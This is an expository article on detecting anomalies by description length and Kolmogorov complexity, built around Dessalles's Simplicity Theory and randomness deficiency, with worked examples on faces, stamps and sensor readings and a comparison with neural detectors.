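# Anomaly Detection by Algorithmic Complexity, Compared with Neural Detectors

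## What anomaly detection asks and how description length is measured

Anomaly detection means finding the items in a body of data that do not fit with the rest. For example, people notice at once when a face in a photograph lacks an eyebrow, although nearly every pixel is normal for a face. Banks look for anomalies among card payments, security teams among network connections, and factories among finished parts. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that an odd record may be a measurement error that an analyst wants to throw away. It may also describe a patient who has survived a cancer for unusually long, in which case it is the record most worth studying.

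A detector judges an instance either against a reference class, the set of N instances (faces, stamps, log entries) that it belongs to, or against a sample of data assumed to be normal. It returns a score, and the user sets the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. A stricter threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. Training a program on labelled normal and anomalous examples seldom works, because labelled anomalies are scarce and the next one may look nothing like them. Ruff and colleagues therefore define anomalies through the normal data alone. If p(x) is the probability density of x under the true distribution of normal data, the anomalies are all x for which p(x) is at or below some small threshold τ. That distribution is usually unknown, so the detector has to estimate it.

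An older definition emphasizes how an observation was generated. The survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2019) quotes Hawkins, who in 1980 called an observation an outlier when it deviates enough from others to arouse suspicion that a different mechanism generated it. Low probability and a suspicious origin often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

### Rare, far from the average, special

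The word "anomaly" is used for at least three different ideas. An instance may be rare, meaning its probability is low. It may be far from the average, like a temperature many standard deviations from the mean. Or it may be special, meaning that something easy to state distinguishes it from other instances.

When you toss a fair coin 100 times, every possible sequence of heads and tails has the same probability, 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. By rarity alone, 100 heads in a row is no more anomalous than any jumble of heads and tails, yet anyone who saw it would suspect the coin. Distance from the average can explain that suspicion, because 100 heads is ten standard deviations above the expected 50. But it can't explain why a sequence that alternates heads and tails throughout would look just as suspicious, since that sequence has exactly 50 heads, the most common count (about 8 per cent of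 sequences have it).

*The Miraculous Universal Distribution* (Kirchherr, Li and Vitányi, 1997) quotes an explanation Laplace gave two centuries ago. We sort possible outcomes into classes, he wrote, and find an outcome extraordinary when its class is small. Sequences that follow "a rule that is easy to grasp" are few, and irregular ones are far more numerous. The paper also retells an exchange from Boswell's life of Samuel Johnson. A Dr Beattie had happened to see hackney coaches No. 1 and No. 1000, the first and the last. Johnson replied that those two numbers were as likely as any other two. He was right about the probability, but the pair is still more striking, as Boswell said.

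A detector that measures distance from the mean can miss anomalies, because someone chose that measure before seeing the data. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing, 2025) gives two examples. In the first, a number drawn from a bell curve is exactly the mean. The curve is highest there and the distance from the mean is zero, but so exact a value is still surprising. In the second, a set of sensors stops transmitting properly and they all return the same idle value. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that sometimes one knows what makes a sample abnormal only after looking at it. Low density can also make ordinary points look anomalous. If the low-density region is huge, points from it may turn up all the time, so the low density of any one point is weak evidence that it is anomalous.

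Whether an outcome is special also depends on what one had reason to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes the randomness of a process from the randomness of its product. A fair coin can yield 100 heads by pure chance, yet the result is orderly. For a coin with heads on both sides, 100 heads would be typical. A numerical measure of order would help, because people judge order poorly by eye. The same entry cites psychological research in which people saw patterns in random data and missed them in data that had some.

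### Code length

Code length is the number of bits (binary digits) it takes to write something down so that a decoder can recover it. Suppose a server log has four kinds of entry. Two bits per entry are always enough, using the codewords 00, 01, 10 and 11. But if the four kinds occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 average only 1.75 bits per entry. These codewords form a prefix code, meaning that none is the beginning of another, so the decoder can split a long run of bits into codewords without separators.

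Kraft's inequality limits how many short codewords a prefix code can have. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves it by giving each codeword of l bits an interval of length 2^−l on a line of length 1. In a prefix code, no two intervals overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. In the server log, the intervals have lengths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which fill the line, so shortening one codeword would mean lengthening at least one other. Conversely, if the intervals for a list of codeword lengths add up to at most 1, a prefix code with those lengths exists.

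The line should be divided in proportion to probability, so that an event of probability p gets a stretch of length p and therefore a codeword of −log2 p bits. Any other division uses more bits on average. This is Gibbs' inequality, which *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) uses to prove Shannon's source coding theorem. Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, so rounding up may add a fraction of a bit. Apart from this rounding, −log2 p is the ideal code length of an event of probability p, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

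If N items are equally likely, each has probability 1/N, and picking one of them takes −log2(1/N) = log2 N bits. This is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the item if each question halves the remaining candidates. Picking one face from 1,024 takes 10 bits, and picking one from a million takes about 20. Dessalles (2019), in *From Reflex to Reflection*, an essay on what artificial intelligence could borrow from human cognition, treats log2 N as the expected number of bits needed to tell one face from all the others in a set.

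For 100 coin flips, the rule gives every sequence a length of 100 bits, because there are 2^100 sequences and all are equally likely. A run of 100 heads therefore gets the same length as any irregular sequence. A code that assumes pure chance only measures how improbable a sequence is, so it can't identify which sequences are special. Identifying them requires a code that can use any kind of pattern to shorten the description.

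### Kolmogorov complexity

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at such a measure in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed reference machine.

A program that prints 10,000 zeros needs only the number 10,000 and an instruction to print that many zeros. For n zeros, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives an upper bound on the shortest program's length of log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n bits plus a constant. The second term covers marking where the number ends, and the constant covers the print instruction. For n = 10,000, the bound is about 21 bits plus the constant. Kirchherr and colleagues contrast the zeros with the string 00100011101011010010, whose shortest description is plausibly the string itself. At least one string of every length is incompressible, meaning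 that no program shorter than the string outputs it. This is because there are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 programs shorter than n bits, and each program outputs at most one string.

Like the zeros, a hundred heads in a row or the alternating sequence can be described in a few words, while a typical jumble can't. Sequences with such short descriptions fit what the philosopher David Lewis called a quasi-miracle, an event that is both improbable and remarkable, such as a monkey typing *Hamlet* by hitting keys at random. That text is no less probable than any other of the same length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chance versus Randomness* recommends Kolmogorov's notion of randomness as a good way to make Lewis's idea precise.

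However, no program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. Then a second program could use it to go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first whose K exceeds a million bits. That second program might be only a few thousand bits long. Since it would itself be a description of the printed string, the string's K would be at most a few thousand bits, which contradicts its K exceeding a million.

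One can still bound K from above. Kirchherr and colleagues describe a procedure that runs all programs up to a certain length in parallel, one step at a time, and keeps the shortest one that has halted with the right output. The length of that program is an upper bound that can only fall. It eventually reaches K, but nobody can tell in general when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may yet halt. An ordinary file compressor gives a cruder bound. It would barely shorten a million binary digits of π, which look patternless even though a short program generates them all. Compressing a string therefore proves that it has a pattern, but a string that the compressor fails to shorten may have one too.

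Sources disagree about how much this hampers practical work. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* states that nobody can approximate K in general "in a practically useful sense". Dessalles replies that probabilities are often uncomputable too, and that what usually matters is how many bits one description saves over another, which is often easy to estimate. On his reference site, *Simplicity Theory*, Dessalles (2008) uses a resource-bounded version of K, which a machine can compute. This version, called description complexity and written C, is the length of the shortest description available to a given observer. An observer who knows powers of two can describe 131072 as 2^17, while others may have to store all six digits.

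### Two views and where they part

In the complexity view, an instance is anomalous when a short description is enough to distinguish it from the rest of its class, and typical when it needs a long one. The description doesn't have to reproduce every detail. An ordinary face takes many words to single out because so many others resemble it, whereas "one eyebrow" may be enough to identify an unusual one. *Simplicity Theory and Probability* (Dessalles, 2008) gives the example of a leaning tower. If no other tower in the country leans, the fact that it leans identifies it, even though it seems more complex than a straight tower because a full description must add the direction and angle of the lean. Ebtekar and colleagues state a related idea for probability distributions. They define an anomaly as an observation that can be compressed further than is usual for the process that generated it,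 and a quantity called randomness deficiency measures this extra compression in bits.

A neural detector scores an instance with a network trained on normal data or on a large general dataset. The network learns its features during training, whereas in older methods an engineer fixed them in advance. The score reflects how far the instance departs from what the network has learned to treat as normal, based on reconstruction error, a learned boundary or an estimated probability. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a dog whose fur resembles some cat's. Pixel by pixel, the dog can be closer to that cat than various breeds of cat are to one another, so distance between raw images is a poor guide to whether an animal is a cat. A network can measure the distance in learned features closer to ears, snouts and whiskers.

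The two views differ on defects that nobody anticipated. Dessalles argued in 2019 that statistical devices can detect anomalies only when they have the relevant dimensions to monitor in advance. On his account, a standard network would treat an erased eyebrow much like a little noise spread over the whole face. He was writing about the standard networks of the time, and experiments are needed to determine whether the weakness comes from neural networks themselves or from how people had been training them.

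They also interpret the failures of generative models differently. Some of these networks learn to assign a probability to any image. If anomalies are improbable, such a model should give an unfamiliar image a low probability and hence a long code. Researchers have found models that assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the images they were trained on. The models may be flawed, or the assumption that an anomaly must have a low probability may be wrong.

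Description length also depends on the language used for the description. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This hardly matters for very long strings, but for a single face or log entry the translation program may be longer than everything else in the calculation. Dessalles concedes this and holds that the problem generally determines the right machine. *The Fish story effect (atypicality)* (Dessalles, 2008) gives the example of the Louisiana crayfish, which has as many as 200 chromosomes. A geneticist, for whom a chromosome count is a simple feature, will find that astonishing, while a layperson may not care. Neural networks raise the same difficulty because, as Dessalles notes, the primitives that image-recognition systems develop in training need not correspond to ours.

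## The complexity view of anomalies

Dessalles first developed the complexity view to explain what people find worth telling each other, and later proposed it for machines. On this view, singling out a normal face takes a long description, while a face with a missing eyebrow can be singled out with a short one. In his 2019 essay, Dessalles adds that one has to weigh how simple a feature is against how many instances share it. A formula from his earlier work makes this trade-off exact.

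### Generating an event and describing it

The formula belongs to Simplicity Theory, a theory of human interest whose main claim is that an event is unexpected if it is simpler to describe than to generate. Dessalles (2008) measures both in bits and defines unexpectedness as the difference:

U = Cw − C

Generation complexity, Cw, is the length of the shortest set of instructions that would make the world, as the observer understands it, produce the event. Cw therefore depends on what the observer believes about causes. Suppose a friend runs into you by chance after crossing five junctions, each with three possible exits. Specifying the friend's route takes five choices among three options, or 5 × log2 3 ≈ 7.9 bits. C is the observer's description complexity, as defined earlier, for a description that singles out the event.

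*Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (Dessalles, 2011) illustrates the difference with a ball that falls through a branching tree. The ball goes left or right at each of five forks, so there are 32 leaves, and sending it to any one of them takes 5 bits. If the leaves all look alike, saying which one it reached also takes log2 32 = 5 bits, and U is 0. If it reaches the only white leaf, generating the event still takes 5 bits, but "the white one" is enough to describe it. Dessalles counts this description as 0 bits because colour is the only visible difference, so U is 5. *Some events require complex combinations of circumstances* (Dessalles, 2008) uses a similar example but subtracts a small number of bits for naming the colour.

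Lotteries work the same way. Any draw of six numbers from 49 takes about 6 × log2 49, or 34 bits, to generate, but the draw 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 takes far fewer to describe. Dessalles also recalls a Bulgarian draw of September 2009 whose numbers followed no pattern but repeated those of the preceding round, so "the same as last time" described them completely.

A short description is not enough to make an event surprising, because the event may be just as simple to generate. Trees in regular rows are easy to describe, but a planter can produce them with a simple plan, so they aren't surprising. Dessalles points out that the same rows would be very surprising on an island where nobody had lived for a long time. White noise, like the flicker on an untuned television, is impossible to predict, but it is as hard to generate as to describe, so its U is 0. This fits with people finding it boring.

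To apply the definition to anomalies, take a reference class of N instances and suppose that the one in front of you came up as in a lottery. The world needs log2 N bits to select it, so Cw = log2 N. You can describe it in two steps. First name a feature f that it has, at a cost of C(f) bits. Then pick it out from the n instances that have this feature, which takes log2 n bits. The shortest description can't be longer than this one, so C is at most C(f) + log2 n. Subtracting this from Cw gives

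U ≥ log2 N − log2 n − C(f)

and the two sides are equal when f is the best feature available. An instance with several odd features therefore gets the highest value that any of them, or any combination of them, yields.

The first two terms together equal log2 (N/n), which is the rarity of the feature in bits. A feature found in one instance in eight has a rarity of 3 bits, and a feature found in one in 1,024 has a rarity of 10. The last term, C(f), is the number of bits needed to mention the feature, as Dessalles (2008) explains in *Conceptual Complexity*. He suggests ranking concepts by familiarity and using the logarithm of a concept's rank as its complexity. The giant panda then takes fewer bits to mention than the Arabian babbler, a bird whose Latin name got fewer than half as many hits in his web search. He calls web hits a somewhat crude measure. Word count is a worse one, and Dimulescu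 and Dessalles (2009) warn in *Understanding Narrative Interest* against confusing it with description complexity.

Dessalles doesn't use prefix codes, because he assumes that something outside the code marks where each codeword ends. This makes his descriptions a little shorter than a prefix code would allow, which matters for bounding the rate of false alarms. If the reference class isn't fixed beforehand, the observer must also describe the class, and the length of that description is subtracted from U. A record in an obscure category is therefore less impressive than one in a familiar category. The user usually gives a detector its class, so nothing is subtracted.

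### Four ways to single out a face

The table below applies the formula to a set of N = 2^20 (about a million) faces. All the numbers are invented. Singling out a face by its position in the set takes 20 bits, so U is 20 − log2 n − C(f).

| Feature | Faces that have it (n) | log2 n | Cost of the feature, C(f) | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing eyebrow | 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Missing eyebrow and a scar | 1 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
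| Two moles at exact distances from the eye | 1 | 0 | 22 | −2 |
| Beard | 131,072 (2^17) | 17 | 4 | −1 |

The missing eyebrow has the highest score even though four faces share it. Mentioning it takes 8 bits and specifying which of the four faces takes another 2, for a total of 10 instead of 20. The exact number of bits for the feature isn't critical, since U would stay positive at any number below 18.

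The beard takes only 4 bits to mention, but one face in eight has one, so mentioning it saves just 3. A feature that takes 4 bits to mention is worth mentioning only if fewer than one face in sixteen has it.

Dessalles gives the example of two moles, 9.2 mm and 17.7 mm to the left of the left eye. Like the eyebrow, they may make a face unique, but he observes that a description with such precise numbers may be as long as the log2 N bits that any face needs. A distance given to a tenth of a millimetre, on a scale of ten centimetres, has a thousand possible values, so it takes about 10 bits. Two distances take about 20 bits, which is already as much as the description could save.

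Adding the scar to the missing eyebrow makes the description unique but lowers U from 10 to 6. The scar adds 6 bits to the description and saves only 2 by reducing the candidates from four to one. In general, each extra bit of description raises U only if it more than halves the number of candidates left. Six extra bits would have to leave fewer than one candidate in 64. With only four candidates left, no addition could save more than 2 bits, so it is better to stop at the eyebrow. The formula can therefore also be used to select what to report about an anomaly. In this case, a good explanation would mention the eyebrow and leave out the scar.

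The halving rule also shows why extra precision seldom helps. Each further decimal in the position of a mole takes log2 10, or about 3.3, more bits to state. If moles are equally common at all positions, each decimal leaves a tenth of the candidates and saves the same 3.3 bits, so nothing is gained. A mole exactly in the middle of the forehead is an exception, because "in the middle" takes few bits to state and still excludes nearly every other position.

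Dessalles gives a similar example in which someone throws six coins on the floor. If they land in a straight line at equal distances, four numbers describe the arrangement: two for the position of one coin, one for the direction of the line and one for the spacing. Generating it takes twelve numbers, two for each coin. The description uses eight fewer numbers, which saves 8 × 6 = 48 bits at 6 bits per number. If the line is also parallel to the edge of the table, its direction takes fewer bits to describe and the saving grows. If the pattern of heads and tails is irregular, mentioning it saves nothing, so the observer can ignore it.

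An observer can discover a relevant feature, such as alignment in the throw, by looking for a shorter description, without deciding beforehand that it would matter. Dessalles finds this ability missing in standard neural networks. However, the formula only compares descriptions that somebody or something has already proposed. An observer who never thinks of eyebrows will not find the 10-bit description, and U will be too low.

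The negative values in the table come from descriptions that are longer than necessary. Once the faces are numbered, any face can be singled out by its number, which takes 20 bits and gives U = 0. The moles and the beard take more bits than that, so a face with no better feature scores 0. Sileno and Dessalles (2023), in *Three Conjectures on Unexpectedeness*, therefore suggest the constraint U ≥ 0 and call descriptions that break it inappropriate, because they add irrelevant information. The 2011 paper had allowed negative values. Dessalles considered the death last week of a 40-year-old woman in some distant place. Choosing the week of her death takes about 11 bits and choosing her among 7 billion people takes about 33, so U is −22 and the news does not interest the observer. Allowing negative values does not affect the ranking of anomalies, since only positive values indicate one.

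Dessalles also converts unexpectedness into a subjective probability, 2^−U. For the missing eyebrow this is 2^−10, or about 1 in 1,000, although only one face in 262,144 lacks an eyebrow. The subjective probability is higher because it doubles with each bit of C(f), the complexity of the feature. Over all possible outcomes, these values add up to more than 1, so they aren't probabilities in the ordinary sense. For example, two unremarkable lottery draws can both have values close to 1. Dessalles accepts this because the values measure how improbable an event seems after it has happened.

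### Features that come in degrees

Some features vary by degree, such as the size of a mushroom, while others are either present or missing, such as an eyebrow. Dessalles discusses features that vary by degree under the name "fish story effect". One can single out an instance that lies k standard deviations above the average of its class by naming the feature, ranking the class by it and giving the instance's position in the ranking. Ranking a million instances takes a computer some time, but complexity counts only the length of the instructions, and the instruction to rank them is short.

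If a fraction p of the class lies at least as far out, then n = pN, and the formula for U becomes

U = log2 N − log2 (pN) − C(f) = −log2 p − C(f)

Dessalles writes the atypicality of the instance as A(k), so that U = A(k) − C(f). For a bell curve and k > 1, he gives

A(k) ≈ 0.72k² + log2 k + 1.33

His page describes A(k) as the logarithm of the number of objects beyond k standard deviations. This must be a slip, because that number shrinks as k grows, while the value of the formula increases. Dimulescu and Dessalles correctly define it as −log2 p, where p is the fraction of instances beyond k. The formula then follows from a standard approximation for the upper tail of a bell curve, p ≈ e^(−k²/2) / (k√(2π)). Taking −log2 of this gives the three terms.

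For an instance four standard deviations from the mean, A(4) = 0.72 × 16 + 2 + 1.33 = 14.85 bits, which corresponds to about one instance in 30,000. If naming the feature takes 5 bits, U is 9.85, nearly the same as for the missing eyebrow. In a class of 2^20, about 35 instances would be at least this extreme. The logarithm of 35 is only about 5 bits, so reading A(k) as the logarithm of a count would give a very different answer.

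With the same 5-bit feature, an instance two standard deviations from the mean has an A of 5.2 bits and a U of only 0.2. A technical feature that takes 15 bits to name would offset all of A even at four standard deviations. This explains why most people are indifferent to the crayfish's 200 chromosomes, because although the count is extreme, a layperson needs many bits to name the feature.

The formula no longer includes the class size N, but it only holds while A(k) is smaller than log2 N. In a class of 2^20 members, the two are equal at about 4.8 standard deviations. An instance further out is probably the only one, so n is 1 and U can't exceed log2 N − C(f), which is 15 bits for a 5-bit feature. Dessalles writes that people perceive such an instance as a record or an impossibility.

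The constants in the formula apply only to the upper end of a bell curve. A detector that looks for both unusually large and unusually small values needs one more bit to specify which end. In data such as incomes, extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve, so the formula would exaggerate how atypical they are. For such data, it is safer to count the instances that lie further out and use n directly.

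### Why a leaning tower is simpler than a straight one

Many people object that anomalies look more complex than ordinary things. The Leaning Tower of Pisa, for example, seems to have all the detail of a straight tower, plus the lean.

Dessalles replies that only the description needed to distinguish an object from others counts. Singling out a straight tower means listing the number of storeys, the columns and other details until no other tower fits. If a tower is the only leaning one in the country, mentioning the lean is enough.

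He adds a small puzzle in which the reader has to find the simple shape among eleven squares and one irregular figure. The answer is the irregular figure, because "the odd one" is enough to identify it, whereas singling out one of the squares takes log2 11, or about 3.5 bits.

People make the opposite mistake with ordinary objects. A window seems simple, but the word "window" describes a whole class, and Dessalles points out that specifying a particular window takes much more information. Likewise, every person is unique, but most are unique only for complicated reasons. There are too few short descriptions for everyone to have one, which also helps limit false alarms. Dessalles interprets some world record attempts, such as wearing 155 T-shirts, as efforts to acquire a short description.

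*Retrodicting Chaotic Systems* (2025), a paper on inferring the past states of chaotic systems, supports this reply. It argues that if a set of objects is itself simple to describe, its outliers must have low complexity. But a simple object need not be an outlier. The value exactly in the middle of a bell curve, for instance, is easy to describe but lies where the data are densest. According to the paper, the link between outliers and complexity is less straightforward when the set isn't simple, for example when it consists of random numbers.

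Some anomalies are more complex than the objects around them, such as one scribbled page in a stack of blank ones. Dessalles includes them by treating complexity itself as a feature, so "the complicated one" singles out the only complicated page. *What Should I Notice?* (Houzé, Dessalles and colleagues, 2022) uses another solution for events in smart homes. It describes an event by a chain of filters, each with a length in bits. To retrieve last year's hottest day, for example, a program keeps last year's events and then filters them by temperature until one remains. An event's description complexity is the fewest bits needed for a chain that retrieves it. Its memorability is the absolute difference between this complexity and the average for similar events, so an exceptionally long description makes an event as memorable as an exceptionally short one.

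The two solutions can give different results. Suppose a thousand events all have equally long descriptions, somewhat longer than the average for similar events. Using the absolute difference from that average makes all of them somewhat memorable. In Dessalles's formula, calling one of them "complicated" still leaves a thousand candidates, so the word may shorten the event's description too little to be worth including.

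### Why rarity is not enough

In 1918 the United States issued a 24-cent airmail stamp with a picture of a Curtiss JN-4 aeroplane. On some copies, known as Inverted Jennies, the aeroplane is upside down. In *Rare objects must be simple to be unexpected*, Dessalles (2008) reports that one sold for $977,500 in 2007, about eight thousand times the price of a regular copy. He believes fewer than 100 exist.

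Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the class contains 2^20 copies of the stamp and that 64 of them are inverted. The rarity of the inversion is 20 − 6 = 14 bits. If "upside down" takes 6 bits to specify, U is 14 − 6 = 8 bits. Suppose also that in another 64 copies, two paper fibres cross at a certain angle and distance from the corner. This feature is exactly as rare as the inversion, but if it takes 25 bits to specify, U is 14 − 25 = −11 bits. With enough effort, one could find some such rare feature in every stamp, so a detector that used rarity alone could justify an alarm for any of them. Subtracting C(f) prevents this.

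The same subtraction stops an observer from making a feature arbitrarily specific. A catalogue might list the inverted stamps in order, so that "the 40th Inverted Jenny" would identify a single stamp. But Dessalles notes that giving the kth stamp's place in the list adds more than log2 k bits. For the 40th stamp this is more than 5.3 bits, while reducing 64 candidates to one saves 6, so the observer gains little or nothing. The extra description may be worthwhile for the first or second stamp, though only for specialists who know the list.

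The stamp example also shows that Cw = log2 N depends on the lottery assumption, which requires that the feature had no influence on which instance the observer came to see. Seeing an Inverted Jenny at an exhibition is much less impressive than finding one on a letter, although the stamp and its description are the same. Exhibitors look for rare stamps, so the presence of one in a display case is easy to generate. The assumption also fails when a hospital scans only patients with symptoms, or when a factory photographs only the parts that an inspector has already set aside. In such cases, log2 N overstates how hard it was to generate the anomaly.

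An expert can also include the rarity of the inversion in a causal story, in which a worker at a printing works made a mistake. Someone who knows how often this happens needs log2(N/n) bits to generate the mistake, which gives the same U as before. A layperson who thinks such misprints are common needs fewer bits, and so will be less surprised by the stamp.

### A test on people's judgements

Dimulescu and Dessalles tested predictions of this kind on 95 participants, mostly engineers and students, using 18 short stories in French. Each story had a gap and three possible ways to fill it. Every participant saw two of the three and had to choose the one that made the story more interesting.

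In one story, the narrator has just bought a Peugeot 106 ColorLine when another car crashes into it. Depending on the version, the other car is the same model in the same series, the same model, or another Peugeot. Describing the shared feature adds no complexity because the narrator's own car already supplies it, so unexpectedness is log2 N − log2 n and should be highest for the most specific match. Participants preferred the same series to the same model by 24 votes to 8, and the same model to any Peugeot by 32 to 4. Another story, about a police seizure, tested a graded feature, the amount of heroin. Participants preferred ten kilograms to five by 28 votes to 13, and five to two by 20 to 11, though the second margin wasn't statistically significant.

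The option that the theory ranked lowest lost both of its comparisons in every story. The option it ranked highest beat the middle one in 17 of the 18 stories, though the difference wasn't significant in four of those. The results support the predicted order fairly well, but they don't show that people's interest grows in proportion to the number of bits. Choosing the better of two stories is also much easier than spotting an anomaly among a million instances.

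The exception was a story about a fine of 400 euros, in which the narrator's account contained exactly 400, 401 or 419 euros. The theory predicted that participants would prefer 400, because it repeats the amount of the fine, but they chose 401 by 20 votes to 13. Dimulescu and Dessalles suggest that people may take 400 for a generic round number, while 401 is both simple and unique. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the votes, and testing it would require a measure of description complexity fixed beforehand.

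## Why a short description counts as statistical evidence

Anomaly detection also needs a measure of description complexity fixed before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise, an observer who chooses the feature after seeing an instance can make almost anything look special. Suppose a set of 2^20 faces varies in 40 independent traits, such as free or attached earlobes, and each trait splits the set in half. Any combination of 20 traits then fits about one face in a million, so an observer could list 20 traits of an ordinary face and claim that the combination had a one-in-a-million chance.

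The same worry applies to statistical tests, because someone who sees the data first can choose whichever test gives the more striking result. *Remarks on "Random Sequences"* (Fitelson and Osherson, 2012) discusses a sequence of coin flips that counts as strong evidence against randomness under a test based on runs (unbroken stretches of heads or tails) but is unremarkable under a test based on the number of heads.

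The C(f) term in the formula for unexpectedness corrects for choosing the feature after seeing the data. In the example of the ordinary face, choosing 20 traits out of 40 takes 37 bits, and stating which form each trait takes adds another 20. The combination has a rarity of 20 bits, so U is 20 − 57 = −37. This correction only works if the observer can't give every feature a short description.

### A budget for features

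Suppose C(f) is the length in bits of the codeword for feature f in a prefix code. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^−C(f) over all features is at most 1. A feature with an 8-bit codeword contributes 1/256 to this sum, so at most 256 features can have codewords that short.

Now take an instance x and add up N/n for all the features it has, weighting each by its share of the budget:

S(x) = sum of 2^−C(f) × N/n

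An instance x drawn at random from the class has a given feature f with probability n/N. When it does, f adds 2^−C(f) × N/n to the sum S, so on average it adds 2^−C(f). The average of S is therefore the total of these budget shares, which is at most 1.

Markov's inequality says that if a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, it reaches a value t in at most a fraction 1/t of cases. Otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. The feature that gives x its unexpectedness U contributes a term of exactly 2^U to S. So whenever U reaches u, S is at least 2^u, and

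P(U ≥ u) ≤ 2^−u

For u = 10, the bound is 1/1,024. In a class of 2^20 faces, at most 1,024 can have a U of 10 or more, no matter how long the observer searches for features. The face without an eyebrow is one of them, since its U was exactly 10.

The bound fails if the observer changes the code after seeing the instance. The two moles in the earlier example took 22 bits to describe. If the observer noticed them and then gave them a 3-bit codeword, U would rise from −2 to 17, but the higher value would not be statistical evidence.

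The bound also needs an adjustment for Dessalles's code lengths, because he doesn't use prefix codes. If the concept of rank r takes log2 r bits, it adds 1/r to the Kraft sum, which can't exceed 1 for a prefix code. The first million concepts add up to about 14. The bound is then 14 × 2^−u, so the observer should subtract about 4 bits from every U. Another option is to convert the ranks into a prefix code. *Retrodicting Chaotic Systems* gives two such codes. The first takes log2(r(r + 1)) bits, about double the plain length, and the second adds only about 2 log2 ln r bits to the plain length. For the concept of rank 1,000, the plain length is about 10 bits, and the two prefix codes take about 20 and 16.

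Statisticians who test many features often use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate of false alarms by the number of tests. With 4,096 features and a permitted rate of 1/1,024, each feature gets a rate of 2^−22. No feature in a class of 2^20 faces can be that rare, so no face could raise an alarm. In terms of code length, the correction assigns 12 bits to every feature, which would reduce the U of the missing eyebrow from 10 to 6.

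A code with unequal lengths penalizes some features less than others. Ebtekar and colleagues describe this as a weighted Bonferroni procedure, in which one chooses a combined test in advance, then searches for its best component after seeing the data. If the observer chooses the lengths badly, the detector will miss anomalies, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

### Randomness deficiency

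So far, every instance in the class has had the same probability. For any other distribution P, the ideal code length of x is −log2 P(x), and the number of bits by which the shortest program beats it is the randomness deficiency:

δ(x) = −log2 P(x) − K(x given P)

The last term is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given access to P, not counting the bits needed to describe P. A typical sample from P has a deficiency near 0, because a program can rarely describe it in fewer bits than the ideal code.

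High deficiencies are rare for the same reason that high values of U are. Raising 2 to the power δ(x) gives 2^−K(x given P) / P(x). Averaging this over draws from P weights each x by P(x), which cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of 2^−K(x given P) over all x. That sum is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. By Markov's inequality, a draw from P therefore has a deficiency of u or more with probability at most 2^−u.

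In a uniform class of N instances, −log2 P(x) is log2 N. A short program can read the codeword of a feature, list the n instances that have it, and output the one at a given position in the list. With this program, K(x given P) is at most C(f) + log2 n plus a constant for the instructions. Hence

δ(x) ≥ log2 N − log2 n − C(f) − constant

The U computed from any feature of x is a lower bound on the randomness deficiency of x, up to a constant that doesn't depend on x. A better feature raises the bound, but the bound holds even if the observer never finds the best one.

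Ebtekar and colleagues discuss a reading of exactly 0. Suppose it comes from a sensor whose readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, recorded to six decimals. The probability of 0.000000 is about 0.4 × 10^−6, so the ideal code gives it 21 bits. A program of only a few bits can output 0, so the reading's deficiency is nearly 21. A reading such as 0.738205 has almost the same probability, but writing down its digits takes about as many bits as the ideal code allows, so its deficiency is near 0.

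Suppose eight sensors each independently record one of 1,024 equally likely values. Any set of eight readings then has an ideal code length of 80 bits. If all eight sensors return the same idle value, 517, a program can state that value once in 10 bits and repeat it, so the deficiency is about 70 bits minus the length of the repeat instruction. Each reading is normal by itself, and the anomaly can be detected without knowing beforehand that 517 is the idle value.

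Deficiency can also detect anomalies that are unusually complex, like a scribbled page in a stack of blank ones. Ebtekar and colleagues show this using strings in which each bit is 1 with a small probability. Suppose the probability is 0.1 and a string of 1,000 bits contains 200 ones instead of about 100. A typical string takes about 469 bits to describe, while this one takes about 727, of which 10 give the number of ones and 717 their positions. But the string is so improbable under P that its ideal code length is 786 bits. Its deficiency is therefore about 59 bits minus a constant, even though it takes more bits to describe than a typical string.

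Ebtekar and colleagues derive a lower bound on the deficiency of a reading k standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. The bound's main term is 0.72k². Dessalles's formula for atypicality has the same main term, although he obtained it by counting instances in the tail. In both cases, the observer must subtract some bits for the description, so the score depends on more than the distance from the mean.

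### A test that dominates the others

Ebtekar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of statistical test. Both assign a non-negative number Λ(x) to each observation, and a large number is evidence against P. In a p-test, the probability under P that Λ reaches 1/ε is at most ε. In an e-test, the average of Λ under P is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, every e-test is also a p-test. S(x) and 2^δ(x) are both e-tests.

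An e-test is like a bet that costs 1 euro and pays Λ(x) euros. If P is correct, the bet makes no profit on average, so a payout of 1,024 euros casts doubt on P. A gambler can put the winnings from one bet on the next, so the payouts of successive independent tests multiply and their scores in bits add up. For example, two independent observations with scores of 6 and 7 bits together give 13 bits of evidence. The reciprocals of two ordinary p-values can't be multiplied in this way. Converting a p-test into an e-test lowers the score. Under one conversion that Ebtekar and colleagues give, a p-test score of 10 bits becomes 4.4 bits.

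A test is semicomputable if a program can approximate its score from below, so the program may find more anomalies the longer it runs. A semicomputable p-test is called a Martin-Löf test, and a semicomputable e-test is called a Levin test. *Universality, optimality, and randomness deficiency* (2014) credits Per Martin-Löf with proving that some Martin-Löf tests are universal, meaning that they detect every kind of non-randomness that any other such test detects.

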